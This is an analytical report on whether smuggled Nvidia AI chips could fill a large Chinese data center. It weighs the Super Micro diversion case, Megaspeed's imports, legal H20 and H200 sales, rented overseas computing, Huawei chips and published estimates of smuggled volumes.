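Nvidia refuses to service smuggled chips, but whether that makes them useless depends on who else can install and repair them. Tom's Hardware expected that Chinese operators might go ahead without Nvidia and accept worse performance because they had no alternative. The lack of support affects only how well and how long a smuggled facility would run, not whether the chips could reach it.

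### "We know of none" and "none can exist"

Bloomberg's sources said they did not know of a network able to fill a large facility. This is a weaker claim than saying no such network can exist, and it supports the stronger claim only to the extent that the sources were likely to have noticed one.

None of the people familiar with the US investigations had previously known about the Xinjiang buildout, even though the companies had described it in filings that reporters could read. They could therefore also have missed a hidden smuggling network. The alleged Super Micro scheme began in 2024, so it was probably well under way when they spoke, although some of them may have known about it and kept quiet.

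The US also spends little on enforcement relative to the trade it has to police. In CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026), Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, puts federal spending on enforcing export controls at $122 million in 2025. The servers ordered in the Super Micro case alone were worth about twenty times as much.

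Smugglers may also find supplies that investigators have not yet had to deal with, such as second-hand chips. Tom's Hardware noted in 2025 that millions of Hopper chips were installed around the world and that some owners would soon replace them with Blackwells. A smuggler could buy the old chips without placing a suspicious order with a server maker. There was no evidence at the time that anyone had tried.

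### How Nvidia states the view in 2026

Nvidia is still the most prominent defender of the sceptical view, but it now defends a narrower version. In December 2025 it said it had seen nothing to substantiate reports that smugglers built "phantom datacenters" to pass inspection and then took them apart to ship to China. After the Super Micro charges in March 2026, it called diversion "a losing proposition across the board" and enforcement "rigorous and effective".

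By October 2026 the emphasis had shifted from whether large-scale smuggling was possible to whether it mattered. Lava, an Israeli security firm, had found 32 B300 chips in the network of state-owned China Telecom. Nvidia did not deny the finding, but replied that, based on recent court cases, diversion was under half a percent, which it considered trivial compared with the computing power China already had (Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*).

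Nvidia did not say what the percentage is a share of, but it then mentioned "tens of millions of GPUs" in service in approved countries. If those are the base, half of one percent of just 20 million chips is 100,000. A Chinese buyer could fill a large facility with that many, even though the loss would be trivial to Nvidia.

Huang stopped flatly denying chip smuggling in December 2026, when he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed every export law and never knowingly diverted anything. At the hearing, Warren accused him of having lied about smuggling to justify his sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, had already welcomed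 the end of Huang's argument that chip smuggling was "fake news", TechSpot reported.

US officials also seem to have moved away from the figure of 25,000. The Business Times reported that by November 2026 they believed the trade was worth billions of dollars, but 25,000 H100s would cost only about $625 million at the server makers' price. The doubt about gathering the chips in one place has held up better. The Shanghai loan documents list one 72-chip cabinet and one other Blackwell server, and Lava could not tell where in China Telecom's network the 32 chips were.

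## Why others say diversion already runs at industrial volume

People who think diversion is already enormous accept that front companies like Hao Global are small. They argue that a company resembling an ordinary cloud provider can buy servers by the thousand without arousing suspicion in the supply chain. Their evidence comes mainly from two cases. US prosecutors accuse three people connected with Super Micro of using such a buyer to supply customers in China, and one of the three has pleaded guilty. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips, and US investigators are trying to establish whether any went on to China.

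### The Super Micro scheme

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarizes the indictment, unsealed in March 2026. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Super Micro in 1993 and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

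Brokers allegedly found customers in China, and Liaw and Chang then told executives at a company in Southeast Asia what to order. Prosecutors call this buyer Company-1. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them from there to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Company-1 was therefore a pass-through company, one that looks like a real data center or cloud business but sends some or all of what it orders to someone else.

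As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, put holds on shipments and began audits, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Prosecutors also accuse Chang of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it seem as if Company-1 had enough data center space for all the servers it was buying.

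Auditors who visited would also expect to see the servers. Prosecutors say the group put out thousands of dummies, non-working replicas of Super Micro's machines, and used some of them in an August 2025 audit. It allegedly reused some of those in December, when the Commerce Department inspected. Surveillance cameras filmed Sun and a broker preparing for that visit by using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers so they could move them. Sun also allegedly made false statements to the Commerce officer.

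### The $2.5 billion and the $510 million

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The indictment alleges that at least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, but gives no total for the rest of the two years. Some news reports treat the whole $2.5 billion as smuggled.

If the other allegations are true, the real total is probably well above $510 million, which covers only about three weeks and only servers assembled in the United States. The thousands of dummy servers also suggest a higher total, because they suggest that thousands of real servers were missing, and $510 million would buy fewer than 2,000. It would buy about 1,800 H100 servers at the roughly $281,000 each that Earthmade allegedly paid, or fewer than 1,600 B200 servers at about $326,000 each, the US price implied by the Financial Times' report on the Chinese market.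 Still, a warehouse full of dummies does not prove that every server Company-1 bought had gone to China.

In the Justice Department's announcement, an FBI official mentions only "hundreds of servers". In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, the same official says "significant quantities" instead. "Hundreds" is hard to reconcile with $510 million, because each server would have to cost more than half a million dollars.

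The indictment names the H100, H200 and B200 among the chips involved. At the prices above, $510 million would buy about 14,500 H100s or 12,500 B200s. Hao Global delivered an estimated 2,200 chips in eight months. The alleged Super Micro diversion involved about six times as many chips in three weeks.

### The guilty plea and the postponed trial

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026. The Indian Express reports that the four counts include conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to obstruct justice. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that he had made a deal with prosecutors. Nobody has disclosed whether he will testify against the others. His sentencing is set for September 2027.

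Sun's plea makes it hard to argue that there was no scheme. It is weaker evidence of the scheme's size, because reports of the plea attribute the dollar figures to prosecutors, not to Sun.

Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond, while Chang remains a fugitive. Liaw's trial was due to begin on November 2. In late October, Patel (2026) reported in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that it had moved to March 2027 because Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to Liaw's defense. If the report is correct, a jury will not hear the evidence on quantities until then.

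Prosecutors have not publicly named the Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* says that the pass-through company was based in Thailand and that the servers went to Alibaba, which denies receiving the banned hardware. A single customer as large as Alibaba could plausibly have run thousands of these servers together. But prosecutors describe several brokers, each with customers in China, and discussions about which locations to ship to, which suggests the servers did not all go to one site.

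Super Micro is not a defendant in the U.S. Attorney's action. In *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), the company said that the alleged conduct violated its policies and that it was cooperating with the investigation. In August it said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. Shareholders have sued the company, accusing it of concealing how much it depended on illicit sales to China.

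The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) reports that the pass-through company provided one in every 20 dollars Super Micro earned in 2024 and 2025. Super Micro may have been easier to deceive than other server makers, since its auditor, Ernst & Young, had resigned in 2024 over concerns about internal controls (Jacobs, *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*).

### Megaspeed's purchases

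Megaspeed attracts attention because of how much it bought and how quickly. Prosecutors have not charged the company, and nobody has pleaded guilty in the case.

Megaspeed began as the Singapore arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state investors. According to Thairath's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation, 7Road sold the unit to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Megaspeed's founder. In November 2023, that company sold it to a Singapore shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, who is now Megaspeed's chief executive. Four days later, Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner.

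Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. In 2024 it committed to buying $2 billion of Nvidia chips over the following year, according to a New York Times investigation relayed in Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. By November 2025, Malaysian and Indonesian customs records showed imports of at least $4.6 billion, about 800 times the cash it held two years earlier. These imports contained about 136,000 chips, more than half of them Blackwells.

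Megaspeed has not explained where the money came from. It could have come from loans or customers' advance payments. Megaspeed also had a real business, operating data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia and renting computing power to Alibaba, which US rules allowed at the time. That makes its case harder to interpret than Super Micro's, in which prosecutors say Company-1 needed false leases to look like a data center operator.

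### What the missing chips can prove

Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when it checked Megaspeed's data centers, according to Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*. If the gap was 50,000 chips, Nvidia would have seen about 86,000.

Fifty thousand chips would fill half of a large facility. They would equal about 50,000 H100e if all were H100s or H200s, and 125,000 H100e if all were B200s.

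A gap like this shows that some imported chips were not at the sites Nvidia inspected when it inspected them, but it doesn't show that they went to China. Servers can wait in a warehouse until a data center has enough power, and some chips may have arrived after the inspections. Megaspeed may have had sites that Nvidia did not visit, or may have resold hardware to a company in a permitted country. Customs records can also count a server twice if it enters Malaysia and later moves to Indonesia.

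Electricity use would be a useful check on these explanations. Running 136,000 H100s takes about 95 megawatts for the chips alone, and Blackwells draw more. Bridge Data Centers had allocated 68.4 megawatts to Megaspeed at one Malaysian site before ending the contract, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. Megaspeed would have needed substantial capacity elsewhere to run everything it imported. Investigators could compare its leases and electricity bills with its purchases, and trace the serial numbers of any chips left unaccounted for.

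Bloomberg's count is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's assurance that all of Megaspeed's chips were where they should be. At the December 2026 hearing, Warren accused Huang of lying when he said Nvidia had counted every chip. According to the transcript published by Hendrix, she pointed to reports that Megaspeed's chips were turning up in Shanghai.

### The servers in Shanghai

The Shanghai reports concern the Yangtze River Delta Project, a data center site with ties to Megaspeed and its founder, Alice Huang. Two Chinese companies installed the Blackwell cabinet and server listed in the loan documents at this site. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that Chinese media have described the site as designed for up to 800,000 servers, but the documented Blackwell hardware is a tiny part of that.

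Gigabyte, which built the cabinet, later traced serial numbers from the site to shipments it had sent to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. The company said the equipment was never meant to go to Shanghai and it did not know how it got there, according to *Tchajwanci vystopovali čipy od Nvidie v datovém centru v Šanghaji*, a report in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny based on Reuters. This is good evidence that Blackwell chips traveled from Malaysia to China.

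It is weaker evidence against Megaspeed. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed months before Gigabyte's shipments, and the Malaysian customer could be another company. Shanghai Shuoyao, the firm that pledged the cabinet as collateral, has links to Megaspeed but describes them as ordinary business cooperation. Bloomberg said it had no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted hardware to the site (Freedom Bunker, *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips*, 2026).

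### Who owns Megaspeed

US investigators are also looking at who really owns Megaspeed. C4ADS concluded from corporate records that the company has a web of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. Nvidia has said that Megaspeed is owned and run entirely outside China and has no Chinese shareholders.

The C4ADS finding is cautious, and hidden Chinese ownership would not by itself show that chips had been diverted. A Chinese-controlled company could keep all its servers in Malaysia and rent them out, and smugglers could also buy servers from a wholly Singaporean company. But Chinese owners would give Megaspeed access to customers and money in China, which could help explain how a company with so little cash bought so much.

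### The November 2026 blacklisting

On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Suppliers now need a license to sell them goods covered by US export controls, and officials will review applications with a presumption of denial.

BIS justified the decision by citing a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion, according to Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. That wording lets the government act on what a company might do, so the listing is not a finding that Megaspeed smuggled chips. Another listed company, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba. Alibaba called Apex's inclusion "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer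 in the Huang scandal*.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the order would block chip sales at all. The order lacks a footnote that the department used in earlier cases to cover goods made abroad, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan. BIS rejected his reading. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* also says the order should work for advanced chips, because a separate rule already covers them wherever they are made.

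The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation that grew out of a Commerce Department inquiry opened in 2024. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it follows US export rules. It has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*.

Some US officials speak as though the matter were settled. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asking whether Nvidia had been selling to "what were obviously pass-through shell companies." Bessent was publicly criticizing the Commerce Department for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner, and he offered no new evidence that its chips had gone to China.

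### Why a large buyer changes the argument

A big pass-through company removes the need to combine many small smugglers to fill a large facility, which the sceptics doubt anyone could do. Hsu's first order from Lenovo was worth $10.8 million, and Company-1's purchases total about 230 times that amount. An organizer with a buyer like this can direct one purchasing department instead of dealing with hundreds of brokers who may be under surveillance or short of stock.

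The hardware is also more useful because a pass-through company can order thousands of matching machines from one manufacturer. A customer who receives all of them can connect them into a single system much more easily.

Large orders are also less suspicious than the sceptics assume, because the AI boom has produced many young companies that borrow heavily and grow very fast. Megaspeed's purchases were therefore unusual but not impossible to explain. Running a real data center makes diversion even harder to spot. If a company keeps 60% of its servers and diverts the rest, visiting inspectors will find genuine machines running real customers' work. To detect the loss, they would have to count every server and compare the total with sales records.

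Unlike a small front company, such a scheme needs someone to finance billions of dollars of orders and a buyer that can appear legitimate for years. Company-1 also allegedly had help from inside the server maker. Compliance staff noticed something was wrong, and prosecutors say it took a board member and a manager to overcome their objections. A pass-through company without such allies might have lost its supply much earlier.

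The table compares the amounts in both cases with the 100,000 chips in a large facility. The Super Micro chip counts are estimates based on the server prices given earlier.

| Amount | Chips | H100e | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| $510 million of Super Micro servers | 12,500–14,500 | 14,500–31,000 | Prosecutors allege that these went to China |
| All $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers | 61,000–71,000 | 71,000–153,000 | Prosecutors allege that the pass-through company bought these, and give no total for the share diverted |
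| Megaspeed's imports | 136,000 | About 240,000, if half were B200s and half H100s | Customs records show that these entered Malaysia and Indonesia |
| A gap of 50,000 at Megaspeed | 50,000 | 50,000–125,000 | Location unexplained; diversion unproven |

Prosecutors expressly allege the diversion of about an eighth as many chips as a large facility uses. The two cases together exceed 100,000 chips only if at least about 70% of Company-1's servers and more than half of the chips in a 50,000-chip gap at Megaspeed went to China. If enough of Company-1's purchases were B200s, they alone could have exceeded 100,000 H100e. The evidence that one buyer can divert more than 10,000 chips in a few weeks is therefore much stronger than the evidence that these two buyers diverted 100,000.

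### The reply that both were found out

Sceptics can answer that both buyers were caught. Super Micro's staff questioned Company-1's orders, federal agents investigated, and one of the organizers has admitted his part. Megaspeed lost its supply from Nvidia, then data center space in Malaysia, and finally its ability to buy advanced American chips without a license. On this view, investigators can find any buyer large enough to fill a big data center.

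That reply has some merit, because a company that imports billions of dollars of chips leaves behind customs entries, bank transfers and leases. Server makers also now know what to look for if anyone tries to repeat the Super Micro scheme. But investigators can't infer from two discoveries how many other large buyers they have missed.

Smuggling can also be discovered too late to stop the shipments. The $510 million of servers had allegedly gone to China by mid-May 2025, about three months before the auditors walked past the replicas and ten months before the arrests. Prosecutors have not announced recovering any of them, and American agents have no power to seize them in China.

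## Why some say legal sales and rented computing matter more

Whether or not Megaspeed diverted any chips, its rental of computing power to Alibaba was legal at the time. Some researchers think such arrangements matter more than smuggling. They accept that smuggling is real, but argue that the biggest Chinese technology companies have had easier ways to get computing power, so a large facility need not depend on the black market. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Tan (2026) concludes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia that they accessed remotely.

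*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, tries to add up China's computing power from every channel. The total is about 2.8 million H100e, roughly a sixth of it from smuggled chips. The table gives the other channels.

| Channel | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips imported legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
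| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Computing rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

A ChinaTalk colleague separately estimated what China's AI services and training runs would need and also got 2.8 million. The match is less reassuring than it looks because ChinaTalk's second estimate assumed that 20% of China's chips are busy at any moment, and assuming 10% would double the answer.

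### Legal imports up to April 2025

Between October 2022 and October 2023, Chinese companies legally bought about 116,000 H800s, enough to fill a large data center. The H800 is a version of the H100 that does arithmetic about as fast but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s to train its V3 model. In principle, 100,000 H800s could do that much work in 28 hours, though ChinaTalk suspects that DeepSeek understated the total.

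ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million of the next chip, the H20, before Washington began requiring a license in April 2025. Epoch AI estimates that these sales were worth almost $18 billion and supplied computing power equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. By arithmetic alone, that is only a little more than two large data centers' worth.

Those figures work out at about $12,000 a chip, or around $80,000 per H100e. The smuggled servers in the $103 million Shenzhen delivery cost up to $51,000 a chip. If those chips were H100s, they cost less per unit of arithmetic than legal H20s did. The H20 was a good substitute for smuggled chips for running finished models, but a poor one for training.

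### Nearly 900,000 approvals, few deliveries

Legal sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 could have filled almost nine large data centers in China. On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released data on license applications from December 2025 through May 2026. Companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips, and BIS approved 879,868, Mathur reports in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that Tencent alone got approval for 150,000, so it could have filled one data center legally.

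Hardly any of these chips arrived. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee that "very few" H200s had shipped (The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*). The largest known deliveries came that summer, when ByteDance and Tencent each received roughly 10,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. These deliveries total about 2% of the chips approved.

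The committee's data list the large orders as "not shipped", probably because the records predate the summer. In late August, Nvidia was still forecasting no data center revenue from China, as Stan (2026) notes in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*. By November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s there. Most of the 900,000 approved chips never shipped, so the approvals don't prove that China no longer needs smugglers.

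### Beijing's limits on buying Nvidia

Much of the delay came from the Chinese side. In the summer of 2025, soon after Washington eased its limit on the H20, Chinese authorities reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to pause purchases during a national security review. State-owned computing hubs had instructions to get more than half of their chips from domestic makers (Tomás, 2025, *China aims to triple AI chip output*). Beijing later barred state-funded data centers from using foreign AI chips, Tom's Hardware reports.

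China's economic planning agency approves each H200 purchase separately. The 10,000 chips that ByteDance and Tencent received were the most it would let each company bring to the mainland, and the rest of their allowance has to stay outside, largely in Hong Kong. The limits seem meant to give the leading laboratories enough Nvidia chips to train models while leaving the rest of the market to Chinese chipmakers.

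These limits probably reduce demand for smuggled chips as well as legal ones. A state-funded data center that is barred from installing licensed H200s would have trouble justifying smuggled ones. The rule doesn't keep out all restricted chips, though, since Lava found B300s in the network of state-owned China Telecom. Among private companies, the limits may even increase demand for smuggled chips. A laboratory that wants 50,000 H200s but is allowed to import only 10,000 has a reason to buy the rest from smugglers.

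### Chinese-made chips

Huawei supplies most of the domestic total. By ChinaTalk's count, China had acquired about 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the stronger 910C by early 2026. ChinaTalk rates a 910C at a little over three-quarters of an H100, so a data center with 100,000 H100e would need about 130,000 of them. Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing’s tech push*, enough for four data centers of that size. Huawei's site at Horinger is already close to that size, with about 81,000 H100e.

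It is difficult for one buyer to get that many chips. According to a leaked transcript of an investor meeting in May 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said he wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a leading model but was allocated 16,000. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine, but Epoch AI also finds a severe shortage, caused mainly by a lack of the fast memory that AI chips need. It expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

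Chinese chips have also been harder to train models on. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek repeatedly failed to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia's, keeping the Ascends for running finished models. That may change soon, because DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's newer Ascend 950 in 2027 (Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

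### Renting computing power abroad

A company in Shanghai can rent computing from a data center in Malaysia, send its data there and get a trained model back. Some Chinese companies have carried the data out on hard drives packed in suitcases. Because the servers stay in the country named on the shipping papers, nobody has to relabel boxes or build dummy servers to show inspectors, and Nvidia can help install and repair the machines. The customer also gets Blackwell chips without paying a smuggler's markup.

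The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chinese AI Company Worked Around U.S. Rules* traces one such deal. The Indonesian telecom company Indosat bought 32 Nvidia cabinets with 72 Blackwell chips each, about 2,300 chips in all, for about $100 million. It bought them only after lining up a customer, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech. Huang said nobody could smuggle these two-ton cabinets, but INF Tech never had to move them. The Journal found no evidence that the deal broke US law.

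Tan considers rented computing more than sufficient for training leading models. In April ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use it for large training runs, because of the delay in sending signals over long distances. That objection seems weak because the chips exchange data mostly with one another inside the building during training, so the distance to the customer matters little. In November ChinaTalk counted rented clusters among those that China could use for such work.

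Estimates of the total cluster around a million H100e:

- King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, sets the limits at 670,000 and 9 million. The low figure comes from rentals that journalists have reported, and the high one from everything available to rent worldwide. King thinks the truth is probably near the low end.
- The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the amount at 1 million in 2026 and expects 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews. China's share of computing from rentals would rise from about a quarter to a third.
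- ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from November 2026, puts it at roughly 1.2 million. That is about a fifth of China's total, but a third of what it could use to train the most advanced models.

These estimates are not independent, since they rely on many of the same press reports and on Epoch AI's data. Cloud companies don't publish what they rent to Chinese customers, and ChinaTalk got no figures when it asked the four major American ones.

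The evidence on individual sites is better. Data centers in Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore, and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100e between January and October 2026, and ChinaTalk thinks their tenants are probably Chinese. Three Johor sites account for about 94% of the capacity that Epoch AI tracks at such places, averaging more than 200,000 H100e each. Chinese companies already use several large facilities outside China if ChinaTalk is right about the tenants, but no comparable facility using smuggled chips has come to light.

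### What a renter gives up

A renter doesn't control the machines, which matters little for most commercial work. But Tan notes that autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions require physical access to chips. An army would also be unwise to depend on a data center that a foreign government could shut down.

Renters can't count on secrecy either. Cloud providers generally say they don't monitor what customers run, but they have the technical ability to, and US law lets intelligence agencies collect information about foreigners from American providers. Tan suspects that this is why Chinese companies prefer to rent in third countries rather than in the United States. Owners of smuggled chips have to hide how the chips arrived, but no cloud provider can monitor what they run on them.

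The greatest risk of renting chips is losing access to them. In early November 2026, after US officials raised concerns, Oracle canceled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent, the equivalent of a large facility. Two weeks later, new US rules began requiring licenses for chips in overseas data centers that provide substantial computing power to Chinese companies. The US government can't cut off access to chips already in China this way.

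ByteDance and Alibaba seem to have wanted more control than a lease gives. They applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Those chips would have about as much computing power as China rents in total. BIS returned the applications without acting on them.

### Chinese-owned buyers in the United States

Chinese-owned companies can also buy advanced chips legally inside the United States. Tan explains that a sale to a company operating there is not an export under BIS's rules, even if its parent company is foreign. In November 2026, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* identified two such buyers.

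RiCloud AI is a data center company in San Jose whose parent, Yuxing InfoTech, has its headquarters in Shenzhen. Yuxing's chief executive has a degree from a university run by the Chinese military. RiCloud became an Nvidia partner within ten weeks of its incorporation and now has priority access to advanced chips. In 2026 it agreed to lease 300 servers with B300 chips to a Taiwanese company known mainly for selling whisky, in a deal worth $120 million. The US government has not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of wrongdoing.

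The other is Aivres, the server maker that sold Indosat its cabinets. It shared a name with Inspur, a Chinese technology group, but changed it after the US blacklisted Inspur companies in 2023. CBS calls Inspur the parent of Aivres, while the Journal reports that Inspur owns one-third of Aivres's parent company. Aivres itself is not on the blacklist.

From April 2024 to February 2026, Aivres shipped at least $5.6 billion of technology to buyers in Southeast Asia, according to trade records that The New York Times analyzed and CBS News cites. About $3 billion of that was computers with Blackwell chips. At the price Indosat paid, $3 billion would buy roughly 70,000 Blackwells, or about 175,000 H100e. The servers went to Megaspeed and to Aolani, another cloud company in Malaysia, which served Alibaba and ByteDance.

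CBS also looked at 2CRSi, a French-owned server maker. Its website lists a company owned by Greg Lui, the defendant in the Earthmade case, as an authorized partner. Lui has pleaded not guilty. 2CRSi has received a subpoena about a customer that it says it had reported to the authorities. It has not been accused of wrongdoing.

The CBS findings show how much a Chinese-linked company can buy without using a front company. They don't show that RiCloud's or Aivres's chips reached China, though Megaspeed, which bought from Aivres, is under investigation for diversion.

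Nvidia's accounts also give some indication of how much Chinese firms buy through other countries. When the company began classifying sales by a customer's headquarters instead of its billing address, the 2024 sales it attributed to Chinese firms rose by $7.9 billion. That figure does not show where the chips ended up.

### Blackwells and the return to smugglers

This view is weakest for Blackwell chips. Washington has never licensed them for China, so a company that wants them in China has to get them through smuggling. In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models on Blackwells. His finding doesn't establish whether they rented the chips or bought smuggled ones.

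Smuggled chips might also matter more for training than their share of the total suggests. ChinaTalk estimated that all of China's AI training would need only dedicated chips equivalent to about 128,000 H100s, which about 51,000 smuggled B200s could provide. The estimate is based on DeepSeek's V3 run, so it is probably too low for 2026 models, but training still needs far fewer chips than China has in total, though it needs the best ones.

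The channels also affect one another. Demand for smuggled chips rose after Washington restricted the H20 and appeared to fall once it lifted the restriction, though Epoch AI could not tell whether demand recovered after Beijing limited H20 imports. A crackdown on renting could also increase that demand. If Chinese companies lost their 1.2 million H100e of rented computing and replaced a tenth of it with smuggled chips, smugglers would have to bring in 120,000 H100e, more than a large facility holds.

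Chinese companies would have other choices, such as Huawei's chips or data centers inside the United States, which the new rule did not cover when BIS issued it. But a cloud company in Johor that lost its Chinese tenants would have thousands of idle Blackwells already outside the United States, and buyers in China would be eager for them.

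## How many chips have been smuggled

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so researchers start from the cases that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered and estimate how many chips went undetected. Two Biden administration officials put the total near 25,000, which would be too few to fill a large data center. If the total is instead several hundred thousand, a single buyer might have collected 100,000.

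The first of the three best-known estimates of how many chips have been smuggled is in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI published the other two in April 2026. All three used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each uncertain number from a plausible range, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times to show how widely the totals vary.

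| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist (CNAS) | 2024 only | 140,000 chips | About 20,000–800,000 chips |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000–1.3 million H100e |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000–1.6 million H100e |

The simulation's results are only as reliable as its input ranges, and several of those are little better than guesses.

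### Counting sellers

Grunewald and Fist multiplied the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sold. The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 vendors online, and Grunewald and Fist found a similar number in their own searches. Some of those vendors might have no stock or run several storefronts, and other vendors might not advertise at all, so they used a range of 38 to 150. They estimated that each vendor sold 17 to 1,000 chips a month.

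The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 vendors, each selling 130 chips a month. That makes 117,000 chips a year, not far below the published median. The low ends of both ranges give fewer than 8,000 chips a year, and the high ends give 1.8 million.

The sales figure is the less certain of the two. The press reports that Grunewald and Fist collected suggested an average of about 200 chips a year per vendor, the bottom of their range. At that rate, 75 vendors would have sold only 15,000 chips. They estimated higher sales because reporters had also found single orders for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips.

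A company in eastern China ordered 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a shell company there with its own website, and rented data center space to hold the chips in case Nvidia sent inspectors. The chips left for China some weeks later. One such order equals a year's sales for 12 vendors at the reported average, so the total number of smuggled chips depends heavily on how many similar orders went unreported.

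Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for single chips. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for single-chip listings. If every listing had the average stock, the total would be about 98,000 chips. The listings are decent evidence that the market exists, but only some sellers on one of the sites gave a number and some listings were probably fake, so the total is a poor estimate of the market's size.

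CNAS also simulated a second route, in which real cloud companies order in bulk and send at least 40% of the chips on to China. It assumed one to ten such companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year. The middle of those ranges would add roughly 65,000 chips, but CNAS gave only a 20% chance that the route was in use in 2024. Prosecutors have since accused the Super Micro group of using such a buyer from 2024 on. If the prosecutors are right, the CNAS estimate for this route was too low.

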